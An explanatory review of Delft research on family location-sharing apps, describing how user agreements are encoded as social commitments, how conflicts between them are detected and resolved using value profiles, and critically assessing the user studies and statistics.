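# Resolving norm conflicts in supportive technology with user values: the work of Birna van Riemsdijk and colleagues

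## The problem: family location apps, values and norms

A family location app lets parents and children share their locations through their phones. Between about 2014 and 2018, four researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands studied how such an app could follow agreements between family members, and what it should do when two agreements conflict.

One of their test cases concerns eight-year-old Mary and her father Paul. Mary is going to the park on her own for the first time, and Paul wants to know when she arrives. Paul also has a meeting from 3pm to 5pm, and because Mary tends to send her location to everybody all day, he asks for no location messages from her during the meeting. Both requests are reasonable, and Mary can agree to both. But if she reaches the park at 4pm, the app will break the second agreement by telling Paul or the first by not telling him.

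Kayal (2017) used this pair of scenarios in *Normative Social Applications*, the doctoral dissertation that contains most of the work. Alex Kayal defended it in Delft in September 2017. Mark Neerincx was the supervising professor, and Birna van Riemsdijk and Willem-Paul Brinkman were co-supervisors. The part on conflicts became a 2018 article in ACM Transactions on Internet Technology, *Automatic resolution of normative conflicts in supportive technology based on user values*, with Kayal as first author and van Riemsdijk as last.

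Van Riemsdijk came to the subject from research on software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, and on the languages for programming them. The University of Twente lists her as associate professor of Intimate Computing since 2019. She says she aims to develop theory and software for technologies that support people in daily life while taking human vulnerability into account. She briefly defines intimate computing as "computing with vulnerability".

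### Values, norms and commitments

Kayal uses the Cambridge Dictionary definition of "value", "the importance or worth of something to someone", so a value is something a person considers important, such as safety, privacy or independence. Many of the values in the project come from a list that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. A norm is a rule that requires or prohibits an action. Some philosophers also count permissions as norms, but Kayal works only with obligations and prohibitions.

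Actions connect norms and values. An action promotes a value if it makes the situation better with respect to that value, and demotes the value if it makes the situation worse. Since norms steer what people and programs do, adopting a norm is one way to promote a value. Kayal expresses this as a schema: in social context S, to promote value V, agent A should adopt a norm N that obliges or prohibits an action, and the action changes the situation in favour of V. In Mary's case, S is the family, V is safety, A is the app on her phone, and N obliges the app to share her location with Paul when she is at the park.

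One action can affect several values. Sharing Mary's location, for example, may promote her safety but demote her privacy. Researchers call it a value tension when technology promotes one value at the expense of another. The term comes from value-sensitive design, a field that tries to account for human values in software development.

The last term is the social commitment, which Kayal takes from 1999 work by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. It is an agreement in which one party, the debtor, owes it to another, the creditor, to do or not do something when a condition holds. Paul is the creditor because he asks, and Mary is the debtor because she accepts. A commitment therefore contains a norm and also records who owes what to whom and under which circumstances.

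### What location apps offered

The apps Kayal examined worked in roughly two ways. Life360 and Find My Friends tracked a phone by GPS and shared its position continuously until the user switched sharing off. This supports family security because a parent can check the child's location at any time. But a child who knows that someone may be looking has to consider this whenever she decides to go somewhere, which in Kayal's view reduces her freedom and independence. In TU Delft's *Is sharing personal data a matter of all or nothing?*, Van Riemsdijk adds that constant surveillance may also weaken the child's sense of responsibility, because somebody can always step in.

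Check-ins, as on Foursquare or Facebook, let users decide when to share their location. This preserves their freedom, but a parent who cares about one particular arrival has to rely on the child to remember to check in and to share the check-in with the right people. Kayal gives the example of a daughter who has put all her relatives on a single list. Her parents want to hear from her when she is in an unsafe area, so she has to share all her check-ins with the whole family. This gives her parents security, but she shares more than anyone needs, and the stream of messages disturbs her relatives' peace of mind. She could keep a separate list for her parents and turn it on only in unsafe areas, but Kayal calls this cumbersome.

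Some apps did allow conditions. For example, a parent could choose to be notified whenever the child was at a certain place. Kayal objects that such a condition typically controls only the notification, not the sharing, because the child's phone has already sent the location data. Kayal also knew of no app in which users could prohibit the sharing or receiving of data, or ask one person to share data with a third. Paul's request for quiet during his meeting is one such prohibition. The comparison covers apps available in 2017 or earlier, and some have changed since.

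### The 2015 proposal

Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015) had already argued more generally, in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, that technology for daily support always operates among other people's norms, and that developers build a few of those norms into the product as fixed rules. Their main example is geofencing, which draws a virtual fence around an area that a child or a person with dementia should not leave. Such a system contains two norms: according to a parent, the child should not leave the area, and if the child does, the system must notify that parent at once.

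This can go wrong in ordinary situations. Someone planning a birthday surprise for the parent may want the child's location hidden from the parent for an afternoon, but the system has no way to include a third person's norm. Or the other parent may come home early and take the child to the shops. The system then sends an alarm, which needlessly frightens the first parent without making the child any safer.

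The three authors do not think developers can solve this by writing an extra rule for each of these events, because the right norms depend on things nobody knows at design time, such as who is in the family's circle this year, what the neighbourhood is like and how far someone's dementia has progressed. They propose that the software store its norms as explicit data, which people with the appropriate rights can add to and change while it is running. They call such software socially adaptive. According to TU Delft's description of van Riemsdijk's project on the idea, the aim is that people should not have to adapt their way of living to the software.

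Van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose more than editable settings. In the shopping case, they want the software to work out that the norm exists for safety, that a trusted adult is with the child, and that it may therefore hold back the alarm. To do this, the software needs a record of which values a norm serves, so values become useful to the program as well as to its designers. This reasoning is also the riskiest part of the idea, because if the software misjudges who the adult is, a parent who relied on the warning does not get it.

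Van Riemsdijk and colleagues see some of this danger. They ask that the software check whether it can comply with a new norm before adopting it, and that it tell users what it cannot guarantee. They also concede that letting people change norms while the software is running may create new opportunities for abuse. The paper is a research agenda, without a working system or a trial.

### Asking families

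If users are to supply the norms, developers need to know what kinds of norms families would want. Kayal and colleagues had already begun to address that question in a study published in 2014. They recruited six parents and six children aged six to eight in a town of about 30,000 people in the south-west of the Netherlands, and held three focus groups.

In the first session, the researchers showed the parents scenarios of an "ePartner", a supportive program on a phone or similar device, and asked how far they agreed with claims about its good and bad effects. Each parent then took home a probe kit for recording family life over three weeks, containing a map, an instant camera, postcards, sticky notes, pens and glue. At the second session, the parents explained what they and their children had collected. An experienced primary school teacher led the third session, with only the children, and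 asked them what they were allowed to do, which technology they used and how they met their friends.

One parent noticed that the kit itself raised the problem the researchers were studying. After drawing the family's routes on the map, the parent told them, "You now know how my kid goes to the football field."

Kayal analysed the transcripts and kit material using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher labels passages with short codes, groups the codes into themes, and builds a model from the connections between them. Many of the passages were judgements that something was good or bad, and Kayal read these as clues to values. One parent remarked that children get strange results when they search for certain words, and asked whether there could be a safe, enclosed internet for them. Kayal rewrote this as a value statement, that it is good to protect children from the unsafe side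 of the internet, and matched it to "family security" on Rokeach's list. Kayal then derived two possible norms from it, that the ePartner is obliged to block websites considered unsafe, or that it is obliged to inform the parent when the child visits one.

Both norms serve the same value, but only the second involves reporting on the child. The value alone doesn't determine which norm to choose, and a family that cared about privacy as well as security might well choose differently from one that cared only about security.

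The analysis produced a model centred on values. Values drive the activities of family life, such as playing with friends or going to church. Concerns, for instance about contact with strangers, threaten values, and limitations such as distance or a child's age obstruct them. Norms can support values by promoting the activities, easing the concerns and overcoming the limitations. The recurring values were family security, freedom, independence, friendship, social recognition, inner harmony (mostly the parents' peace of mind) and responsibility.

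Only twelve people took part, all from one town, and the researchers recruited them through a snowball sample, in which one contact suggests others. That contact sat on the school board and was active in a youth centre and a local community website, so the families may have been more involved in local life than most. A second researcher checked passages containing about a fifth of the codes, accepted roughly 60% of those codes, called 20% questionable and rejected 20%. Kayal agreed with about half of the rejections and changed those codes. The second researcher was judging existing labels, not coding the passages afresh, so 60% is not a high figure.

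The part of the model about norms also has a different source from the rest. The activities and worries came from the families, whereas Kayal took the link from values to norms from the philosophical and design literature and illustrated it with the families' remarks. The study gave the team enough to decide what to build next, a language for commitments and an app that uses it, but it could not show that norms in an app would support anyone's values.

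### Family tracking since then

When Kayal was writing, evidence on how many families used such apps was mixed. A survey of 920 British parents, published in 2012, found that tracking was not common, while Life360 reported more than 34 million user families in the United States. Tracking has since become ordinary, at least for older children. According to *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, 76% of American parents of teenagers had location tracking activated and 34% checked it daily. Parents who checked about once a week had the most favourable family profile, while those who rarely or never checked and those who checked at least daily reported less warmth and more conflict. These are correlations, and a parent may well check more often because a teenager is already in trouble.

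Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2025) surveyed 525 pairs of parents and adolescents in the Netherlands for *Tracking Teens* and found that 99.6% of the parents digitally tracked at least one of location, school activities or finances. In a Mott Poll (2026) of 1,542 American parents, half tracked a child aged 18 to 25 at least occasionally (Michigan Medicine, *When should parents stop tracking their kids' location?*, 2026). A quarter of those who tracked said it sometimes made them more anxious than reassured, so for them the app can demote peace of mind, the value it was meant to support.

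The fullest recent account of young people's views is a Belgian study, *Intimate surveillance of the ordinary* (2026), in which Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues held 21 focus groups with 147 people aged 13 to 16. Most used location tracking with parents, friends or both, and were not much bothered by it as long as others followed some unspoken rules. Only close and trusted people should have access. Nobody should watch continuously, and parents should look only when something is unusual, for example when a child is late or not answering the phone. The location should also confirm what the other person already expects, such as the usual route from school. Participants found it controlling to use tracking to check whether a teenager had kept to an agreement.

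When someone broke these rules, the teenagers joked about "stalkers", revoked access or got round the tracking. One girl paused her location because her best friend sometimes checked it every 20 minutes. Revoking access was common among friends but much harder with parents, who the participants thought could impose tracking because they were parents. The teenagers were therefore more inclined to get round their parents' tracking. Some left the phone at a friend's house and went out, some cut the internet connection so that the map kept showing an old position, and a few had a second phone.

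Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) uses what it calls digital consent to distinguish collaborative oversight from controlling surveillance. A social commitment involves consent, since the debtor must accept it, but the Belgian interviews suggest that a teenager's acceptance may mean little when a parent makes the request.

These teenagers are much older than the children in the Delft study. On younger children, Dereymaeker and colleagues cite Sukk and Siibak, who found in 2021 that children aged 8 to 13 viewed parental tracking positively and did not consider it a breach of privacy. But the children wanted their parents to tell them about the tracking and give them a chance to negotiate its limits.

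## How the app represents agreements, and how users judged it

For an app to follow Paul and Mary's agreements, they must be written in a form that software can process. Kayal started from five situations in the focus group material. Parents want to know when a child reaches school or a friend's house. A mother wants either herself or the father to be told when a child enters a dangerous area. During dinner or homework, a parent doesn't want location messages from outside the family to reach the child. A busy parent wants fewer messages. Parents don't want strangers to know where their child is.

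In these situations, people other than the phone's owner must be able to set rules. A rule may apply only at a certain place or time, and it may require or prohibit sharing or receiving a location. Sometimes it must also mention a third person, such as the father.

### Five parts

Kayal first wrote a commitment as a tuple, which is an ordered list with a fixed number of places:

⟨C, D, n, t, e⟩

C is the creditor and D is the debtor. The normative effect, n, is the obligation or prohibition of some action. The trigger, t, is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the expiry, e, is the condition that ends it. Paul's two requests to Mary then look like this:

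⟨Paul, Mary, obligation (share location with Paul), Mary enters the park, Mary leaves the park⟩

⟨Paul, Mary, prohibition (share location with Paul), 3pm, 5pm⟩

The expiry doesn't have to be the reverse of the trigger. For example, a family could have a rule that starts when dinner begins and ends when a guest leaves the house.

The researchers interviewed four children as a group, and then four of their parents, to find out whether people's own rules would fit into these five parts. They used comic-style storyboards of two stories. In one, a girl walks to school alone, and in a second version her mother asks her to check in on a handheld device when she arrives. In the other, a boy sits bored at home, unaware that two friends are playing nearby, until a device shows him where they are. The participants said whether they recognised the situation from their own lives and how they thought it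 would go with the device.

In about an hour of recordings, Kayal found 12 statements about what somebody should or should not do, and 11 of them fitted the tuple. The exception was a parent's remark that the school should inform parents if their child does not arrive. It doesn't specify how late a child must be to count as not having arrived, so software has no trigger to check. The tuple did fit another parent's statement that the school should call if a child is not in class five minutes after the start. Kayal takes the difference as an example of how people generally rely on common sense for details that a program needs spelled out.

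The check covered only twelve statements, and it was not independent because some participants had also taken part in the earlier focus groups. The result also applies only to the tuple, which can hold any action and any condition, and not to the much narrower sentence form that the team put into the app.

### The sentence form

In the final model, a user makes a commitment by completing this sentence:

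I want [debtor] to [not] [share / receive] location [with / from] [third party] if [place or time], [for one instance / valid until removed]

The creditor no longer has to be specified, because the creditor is always the "I" who writes the sentence. The third party can be "me", a named person, or a group such as friends, family or everyone. A single condition replaces the trigger and expiry. If the condition is a place, the norm starts when the debtor enters it and stops when the debtor leaves. If it is a time, the user gives a start and an end. Paul's first request becomes "I want Mary to share location with me if she is at the park, valid until removed".

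The model also restricts who can make requests of whom. The interviews suggested that people would not want commitments between a parent and someone else's child, and that adults already had text messages and WhatsApp for arranging things with each other. Parents can therefore make requests only of their own children, and children only of their parents and other children.

Kayal left out several other options to keep the sentence simple. Users cannot combine conditions with "and" or "or". They cannot name an activity, so a family has to enter dinner as a period such as 18:00 to 19:00, which will be wrong if dinner is late. They also cannot use facts about a third person, either as a condition ("when Mary's friend is at the park") or as the information to share ("tell me where Mary's friend is").

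So the score of 11 out of 12 does not apply to the app. Kayal prints four of the statements that fitted the tuple, and only one, that a daughter should call when she reaches school, fits the sentence form more or less directly. The parent who wanted a call after five minutes could not enter that request in the app, because a teacher cannot be the debtor and the sentence cannot express that a child is absent.

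The ban on combined conditions can also lead to conflicts. Paul needs two commitments only because he can't ask in one sentence to hear about the park except during his meeting. Kayal proposes adding "and" and "or" in a later version, which would let Paul avoid the conflict, but only if he anticipated it.

### From request to compliance or violation

Kayal describes a commitment as passing through a series of states. When Paul completes the sentence about the park, the commitment is "constructed", and his app sends it to Mary's, where it is "received". If Mary rejects the commitment, it ends. If she accepts, it becomes "conditional", meaning it is in place but does not yet require anything.

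When Mary enters the park, the condition comes true and the commitment becomes "detached", the field's usual term for one that now requires action. Mary's app complies with the commitment if it shares her location with Paul and violates the commitment if it doesn't. When she leaves the park, the commitment becomes conditional again until her next visit. It ends when Mary cancels it or Paul releases her from it. A commitment for one instance ends automatically once the app complies with it or violates it.

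Mary's app has to act, but it may still depend on Mary. With continuous tracking, it could share her location as soon as she entered the park. But the team built a check-in app, and Kayal's description of it mentions no automatic check-in, so Mary has to check in first. A commitment in this app therefore solves only half of the problem with check-ins. It ensures that Mary's check-in goes to Paul whatever her list settings are, but Paul still hears nothing if she forgets to check in.

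Kayal allows commitments to be violated for two reasons. Existing apps treat a user's settings as rules without exceptions, which can harm the user in an emergency. Commitments can also conflict, as Paul's two requests do, and the model then needs a state for the one the app breaks. The model attaches no penalty to a violation, but Kayal suggests that a record of violations could be useful, for example to remove a commitment that the debtor never keeps.

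Kayal adapted the lifecycle from one that Singh and Telang published in 2012, making three main changes. The original skips the stage of asking and accepting, as is common in research on commitments between software agents. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, for instance, a new commitment goes straight from "null" to "active". Kayal added the constructed and received states because in a family one person makes a request and another has to agree to it. Kayal also let a commitment apply repeatedly, whereas in the original it ends once the debtor has complied with it or violated it.

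The remaining change in Kayal's version is that a debtor can cancel a detached commitment without violating it. In Singh and Telang's version, cancelling is a violation, but a commitment that stays valid until someone removes it could then trap the debtor. Kayal's change gives Paul a weaker assurance, since Mary can cancel at the park gate without violating the commitment. He would at least find out, because the app notifies the other person when someone deletes a commitment.

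### Can people write the rule they mean?

The team then turned the sentence into a web menu and tested it online. They left out the choice between "one instance" and "valid until removed", and assumed that the debtor would accept. They recruited 420 people in five English-speaking countries through the crowdsourcing platform Microworkers, and excluded four who gave wrong answers to simple questions that checked whether they had read the text, leaving 416. Each participant watched a short video, practised once and then did four tasks chosen at random from a set of 16.

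Each task described a family situation in a few lines. In one, Jason's father is running late, so his mother will collect him from day care. The participant, as the father, has to make sure Jason finds out when she arrives. The researchers had one intended answer for each task. For this one, it was that Jason should receive his mother's check-ins while he is at day care. The 16 tasks covered every combination of obligation or prohibition, sharing or receiving, creditor or someone else as third party, and place or time.

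Between 59% and 65% of participants gave the intended answer on each of their four tasks. The menu offered many combinations, so guessing would rarely have produced that answer, but about four in ten attempts still ended in a different rule. The easiest task, with a success rate of 81%, was to create an obligation to share location with the creditor at a certain place. The hardest, at 40%, was to stop a child from receiving his friends' check-ins at school.

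Participants solved about 67% of the tasks about sharing but 57% of those about receiving. They solved about 70% when the creditor was the only other person involved and 53% when the rule named someone else. Kayal had found that existing apps lacked rules about receiving and rules that name someone else, so the model's additions were also the parts that people found hardest to use.

Kayal points out that an answer the study counted as wrong could still be relevant. In one task, participants had to block friends' notifications to Mary between 6:30pm and 8pm, and many chose "if she's at home" instead of the time. That rule covers the evening if Mary is at home, but it would also block her friends' check-ins all weekend whenever she was at home, and in a real family she might not discover this until she had missed something.

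Participants rated the menu 5.75 on a six-item usability questionnaire. The benchmark from earlier research was 5.29, which puts the menu closer to components that people find easy than to those they find difficult. After each task, participants rated how much their commitment helped with the problem, on a scale where 5 meant no contribution and 10 was the maximum. The average was about 7.8. Prohibitions scored 8.1 and obligations 7.6, which supports Kayal's decision to include prohibitions.

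The usefulness scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers wrote every situation so that one of the model's sentences would solve it, so the study could not show how often families have such problems. The ratings also had little relation to whether people had written the intended rule. The notification task had a success rate of only 46% but shared the highest usefulness score, 8.4. The researchers did not ask whether participants had children or compare the menu with any other kind of setting.

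### Children try the app

In the last test, Kayal, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2018), in *Socially adaptive electronic partners for improved support of children's values*, compared two versions of an Android app to test the project's main claim, that commitments help an app support people's values. In the basic version, children sorted other users into lists of family, friends and others, then chose which lists could see their check-ins and whose check-ins to receive. The second version added a menu for making commitments. The person who received a request for a commitment could accept it or decide later, and an accepted commitment overrode the list settings.

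Thirty-four children aged six to eleven, 28 of them girls, took part at three after-school day-care centres in the province of South Holland. Each child was to use both versions, in sessions of about an hour a week apart, and half the children started with each version. Thirty-one came to both sessions.

The researchers gave the children "mission" cards with tasks to carry out. Some tasks taught the app's functions, for example by having the children go to the school yard and make sure friends knew about it. Others imitated everyday situations, such as asking a friend to let you know whenever they are in the upper atelier, or making sure one friend can't find out where you are until six o'clock.

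After each session the children filled in a questionnaire about what would happen if they used the app in future. For example, they rated whether finding out where their friends were would become much less easy, stay the same or become much easier. They marked each answer on a line, and the researchers measured the mark's position with a ruler and converted it to a score from 0 to 10, with 5 in the middle. Higher scores are better on every row below.

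| Children's average score | Basic app | With commitments | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 6.8 | 7.4 | yes |
| Independence | 6.2 | 6.6 | yes |
| Family security: parents worry less when the child goes to school alone | 6.0 | 6.5 | no |
| Family security: parents know exactly where the child is | 8.0 | 7.5 | no |
| Usability | 7.3 | 8.2 | yes |

The children expected the version with commitments to do somewhat more for friendship and independence, and they found it easier to use despite its extra menu. This is modest evidence for the idea. The scores are predictions by children who had just spent an hour playing with a new app, and nobody measured whether they saw more of their friends or went out alone more often. Only two children used the app at home, in a two-week pilot to check whether they could handle the app and the questions. The researchers also made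 ten comparisons between the versions and report no correction for this, and none of the significant differences reached the stricter 1% level.

Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that the missions favoured commitments. Of the 37 missions, 20 had extra solutions that used the commitment menu. They write that under less ideal conditions the difference might disappear or even reverse. A researcher also walked round about every seven minutes and noted whether each child seemed, for instance, engaged or bored. With the basic app, 72 of 169 observations were negative, compared with only 9 of 167 with commitments. The missions may explain part of this striking difference, because children with the basic app may have been frustrated by cards that required things their version did not do well. There was also only one observer, who could have guessed from the children's screens which version they had.

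The independence score originally combined 11 questions, but the researchers removed four because the answers were not consistent enough with one another. Two of the removed questions asked whether parents would treat the child less like a child and whether they would tell the child what to do less often. Many people would consider these central to a child's independence, but the improvement from 6.2 to 6.6 does not take them into account.

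Most of the values from the focus groups also dropped out of the analysis. The researchers did not analyse freedom and social recognition separately because all the questions on them were part of the sets for independence and friendship. They dropped inner harmony and responsibility because each had only one question. The questionnaire never covered privacy, although the article gives the risk to privacy and responsibility as a reason for developing commitments. Kayal's dissertation concludes that commitments support the intended values "while posing minimal risk to other values", but the study could not establish this for values it did not measure. The dissertation does warn that the tested values are by no means representative of all those that matter to users, but the journal article, published a year later, omits this warning.

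The ratings are the same in both publications. The article swaps the two app versions' reliability figures for independence, and its statistics for the observed behaviour differ slightly, but neither change affects the conclusions. The team also put the data online as *Data and analysis underlying User study location-sharing mobile app the Netherlands* (2018), so others can check the figures.

No parents took part in the sessions, which may be the most important limit for an app meant for families. Kayal and colleagues suggest that this may explain why family security did not improve, since parents may care more about that value than children do. The absence of parents also limits what the study can show about control. The children did not feel that either version acted "like a boss" over them. On a scale where 10 would be a clear yes, the average score was 1.5 for the basic app and 2.2 for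 the one with commitments. But the requests they received came from other children at the day-care centre, who are easier to refuse than parents.

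## How the app detects a conflict and predicts the user's choice

Once Mary has accepted both of Paul's requests, her app may be unable to keep the two agreements at the same time. It has to detect the conflict and then choose which agreement to break.

### Five tests for a conflict

Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, count two commitments as conflicting if they pass five tests:

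1. They have the same debtor.
2. One is an obligation and the other is a prohibition.
3. They concern the same action, either sharing or receiving.
4. Their third parties overlap, meaning that at least one person belongs to both.
5. Their conditions overlap.

Two places overlap only if they are the same place, and two periods overlap if they have some time in common. A place and a period always overlap, because the debtor could be at that place during that period.

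Paul's requests pass all five tests. Mary is the debtor and Paul is the third party in both. One request obliges Mary to share and the other prohibits it. The park is a place and 3pm to 5pm is a period, so the conditions overlap.

The tests find possible conflicts, including some that will never happen. They would report a conflict between a rule for when Mary is at school and a rule for 8pm to 9pm, although she is never at school then. The tests can also miss real conflicts. The app treats places with different names as different places, so it would not detect a conflict between a rule for the park and a rule for the playground inside it.

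Kayal notes that the tests suit only this app's sentence form and requests from a single creditor, and calls them "fully sufficient" for that purpose. Even within those limits, the tests miss some problems. Suppose a mother asks her son to share his location with his sister when he is at the park, and asks the sister not to receive his location between 3pm and 5pm. The debtors and the actions differ, so the app finds no conflict. If the son is at the park at 4pm, his phone sends his location and his sister's phone blocks it. Both children have kept their agreements, but the sister doesn't find out where he is.

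### The usual policies

Researchers who study norms for software agents have several standard ways to settle a conflict between two norms. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) divides them into policies that rank the norms and policies that change one of them. A ranking may favour the later norm, the norm from the higher authority or the more specific norm. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) illustrates the preference for specific norms with two table-manners rules: don't eat with your fingers, but do so if you are served asparagus.

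Most of these policies don't help Paul. Both requests come from him, so neither has more authority. Neither is more specific, since one depends on a place and the other on a time. The app could narrow one request, for example by making the park request inactive from 3pm to 5pm, but it would first have to know which one Paul would rather narrow. Only the policy based on order resolves the conflict. If Paul made the meeting request second, Mary's app doesn't tell him she has arrived.

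There is a logical case for giving the later norm priority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, show that this policy follows when two norms truly contradict each other, and they call the preference for specific norms a "red herring". If you are told to cook on Monday but not to cook vegetables that morning, you can obey both rules by cooking something else, so the more specific rule holds because the two don't conflict. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use similar reasoning in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that follows a user's changing instructions on matters such as who may see their medical records. SocialBot's rules would also give priority to the later of Paul's two requests.

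The Delft app also gave priority to the most recent commitment. But Paul may have made the meeting request second without noticing that it could overlap with Mary's trip, in which case the order would be weak evidence of what he wants. Kayal and colleagues argue that users create these norms to get better support for themselves, so the app should resolve a conflict the way the user would prefer. They propose predicting that preference from the user's values. This was unusual at the time, since Santos and colleagues found that research on norm conflicts had hardly addressed ethical questions.

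### Value profiles

The method uses five values, with definitions that Kayal and colleagues adapted from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. All five apply to the user and the user's family:

- **Friendship** is building friendships and a social life, and being recognised by others in the social circle.
- **Privacy** is freedom from unwanted intrusion and from undesirable sharing of information.
- **Safety** is freedom from danger or harm.
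- **Independence** is being able to do what one needs to do without another person's control or support.
- **Responsibility** is knowing the tasks one is expected to do and being able to do them.

The list leaves out two values from the focus groups, social recognition and inner harmony, because these largely coincided with friendship and family security in this setting. The researchers added privacy, which they took from earlier research on data sharing.

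A general value profile consists of five numbers that sum to 1 and represent how important each value is to the user in general. The user would enter it once, when setting up the app. A commitment value profile has the same format, but its numbers represent how far a particular commitment supports each value relative to the others. The user would enter one whenever a debtor accepted a request.

The app then compares each commitment's profile with the general profile. With VPg for the general profile and VPc1 and VPc2 for the profiles of the two commitments, the formula is:

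Prediction = |VPc2 − VPg| − |VPc1 − VPg|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. The app does the calculation separately for each value, so the result is a list of five numbers. A positive number favours commitment 1, because it is closer to the general profile on that value, and a negative number favours commitment 2.

Kayal and colleagues give this example:

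| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General profile | .1 | .2 | .3 | .2 | .2 |
| Commitment 1 | .1 | .2 | .2 | .4 | .1 |
| Commitment 2 | .2 | .1 | .5 | .1 | .1 |
| Distance of commitment 1 | 0 | 0 | .1 | .2 | .1 |
| Distance of commitment 2 | .1 | .1 | .2 | .1 | .1 |
| Prediction | .1 | .1 | .1 | −.1 | 0 |

Friendship, privacy and safety favour commitment 1, independence favours commitment 2, and responsibility favours neither. The article prints .2 for safety instead of .1, an arithmetic slip that doesn't change which commitment safety favours.

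### Problems with measuring distance

The safety column shows a weakness in the formula. Safety is this user's most important value, and commitment 2 supports it much more than commitment 1 does. But the formula counts safety in favour of commitment 1, because commitment 1's .2 is closer to .3 than commitment 2's .5 is. A commitment can therefore be penalised for supporting the user's most important value too strongly.

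The method of comparison can change the outcome. Kayal and colleagues don't give a fixed rule for combining the five distances, but the simplest is to add them up. The total is .4 for commitment 1 and .6 for commitment 2, so commitment 1 wins because its total is lower. Another method is to multiply each commitment's support for a value by the importance of that value and add up the results. Commitment 2 then wins with the higher score, .23 to .21.

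A family can have one agreement for safety and another for privacy, and neither has to be balanced by itself. Distance would make sense only if users wanted every commitment to reflect the same balance of values as their general profile.

The profiles also leave out information that is important in a method meant for value tensions. Because the numbers in a commitment value profile are shares of a total, they cannot show that a commitment demotes a value. An agreement that badly damages a child's privacy and one that has no effect on it would both get a zero for privacy. The profile also cannot show how much a commitment helps overall, so a vital agreement and a trivial one can look the same.

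### The experiment

Kayal and colleagues tested whether value profiles predict what people prefer. They recruited 400 adults in English-speaking countries through Microworkers, paid them a dollar each and excluded four who failed a reading check. Of the remaining 396 participants, 156 were legal guardians of a child. The website randomly assigned each person to play either a parent or an eight-year-old.

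Participants first resized the slices of a pie chart to show how important the five values were to their character. Then, for each of eight family situations, they wrote a request with the app's menu and used another pie chart to show how much the request supported each value. At the end they filled in the first pie chart again.

The situations came in pairs, such as Mary's trip to the park and Paul's meeting, and the intended requests in each pair conflicted. If a participant's actual requests also conflicted, a window showed both, and the participant moved a slider towards the one they preferred.

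Four pairs per participant allowed for up to 1,584 conflicts, but in 517 cases the participant did not write two conflicting requests, which left 1,067 to analyse. Participants preferred the later commitment in 65.5% of these. They preferred the obligation 62.9% of the time, although participants in the earlier menu study had rated prohibitions as somewhat more useful.

The researchers then fitted eight statistical models to the answers. Every model included the order of the commitments and an adjustment for each participant, since some people may lean towards the later option more than others. The models differed in whether they included norm type and value profiles. They estimated a separate weight for each of the five numbers in the prediction, rather than applying a fixed rule of choosing the closest commitment.

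The value information also came in two versions. One used the participant's own view of what each commitment supported. The other used the average view of all participants, but still compared that average with the participant's own general profile.

| Information added to order and participant | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Values, with the participant's own view of each commitment | 72.3% |
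| Values, with the group's average view | 74.4% |
| Values, with both views | 75.1% |
| Norm type | 77.6% |
| Norm type and values, own view | 77.8% |
| Norm type and values, group's view | 77.0% |
| Norm type and values, both views | 77.9% |

The user's values improved the model's predictions when it had no information about norm type. Norm type alone improved them more, and the app can already identify it from the word "not" in the request.

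Adding all the value information to norm type raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, or about three conflicts out of 1,067, but Kayal and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement. Both results can hold because accuracy depends only on which commitment the model gives the higher probability, whereas the significance test also takes into account how high that probability is. If value profiles raise the estimated probability of the correct choice from 60% to 70%, the model fits the data better, but its prediction stays the same. Adding the group's average view even improved the fit while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.0%. The result is some evidence that values are related to people's preferences, but very little evidence that an app that already uses order and norm type would make better choices by asking about values.

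The group's view worked at least as well as the participant's own, which could spare users from filling in a pie chart for every commitment. But in the experiment, a large group had rated the same 16 ready-made requests. A family that writes its own rule about Grandma's house would have no such ratings, so the app would need another way to estimate which values the rule supports.

### How far the figures can be trusted

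The preference for later commitments may be partly due to the screen layout. The later commitment always appeared on the right of the slider, so people who tended to move the slider to the right would seem to prefer it. The researchers also counted neutral answers as preferences for the later commitment. They acknowledge that position may have mattered and respond that the effect of recency is better documented, but the work they cite is about memory. Participants had also written the second request only moments before they chose, whereas in a family weeks may pass between two agreements.

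Kayal and colleagues report no test on answers held out of the fitting, so the accuracy figures measure how well the models reproduce the data they were fitted to. The adjustment for each participant makes this problem worse, because it is based on at most four answers per person, including the one the model then "predicts".

A new user has no earlier answers on which to base a prediction. The coefficients of the model with norm type imply that a typical person chooses the later commitment about 77% of the time when it is an obligation and about 53% when it is a prohibition. Both figures are above half, so the best guess for a new user is the later commitment, whatever its norm type. That guess is right about 65.5% of the time. The rise in accuracy to 77.6% therefore depends on the adjustments for individual participants.

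The signs of the value coefficients are also puzzling. The models code a preference for the first commitment as 0 and for the second as 1. A positive number in the prediction is supposed to favour the first commitment, so the coefficients should be negative. But every significant value coefficient is positive. Taken literally, this means participants tended to choose the commitment that was further from their general profile. The researchers may have subtracted in the opposite order in their analysis. The result could also be real, because someone who wants as much safety as possible may choose a commitment whose safety figure is far above the one in their general profile. The data are online as Kayal (2017), *Automatic conflict resolution of social commitments using value-based models*, so other researchers could check this and run the missing test on held-out answers.

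No coefficient for privacy was significant in any model, but this doesn't show that privacy is unimportant to families. Participants' answers about privacy were less consistent between the start and end of the experiment than their answers about any other value, with a reliability of .52, below even the lenient threshold of .6. Few of the situations involved privacy, either. Of the eight prohibitions in Kayal's list, five spare someone unnecessary messages, two protect a child's schoolwork, and only one, in which a boy tells everybody that he is at the park, is about who should know where a child is.

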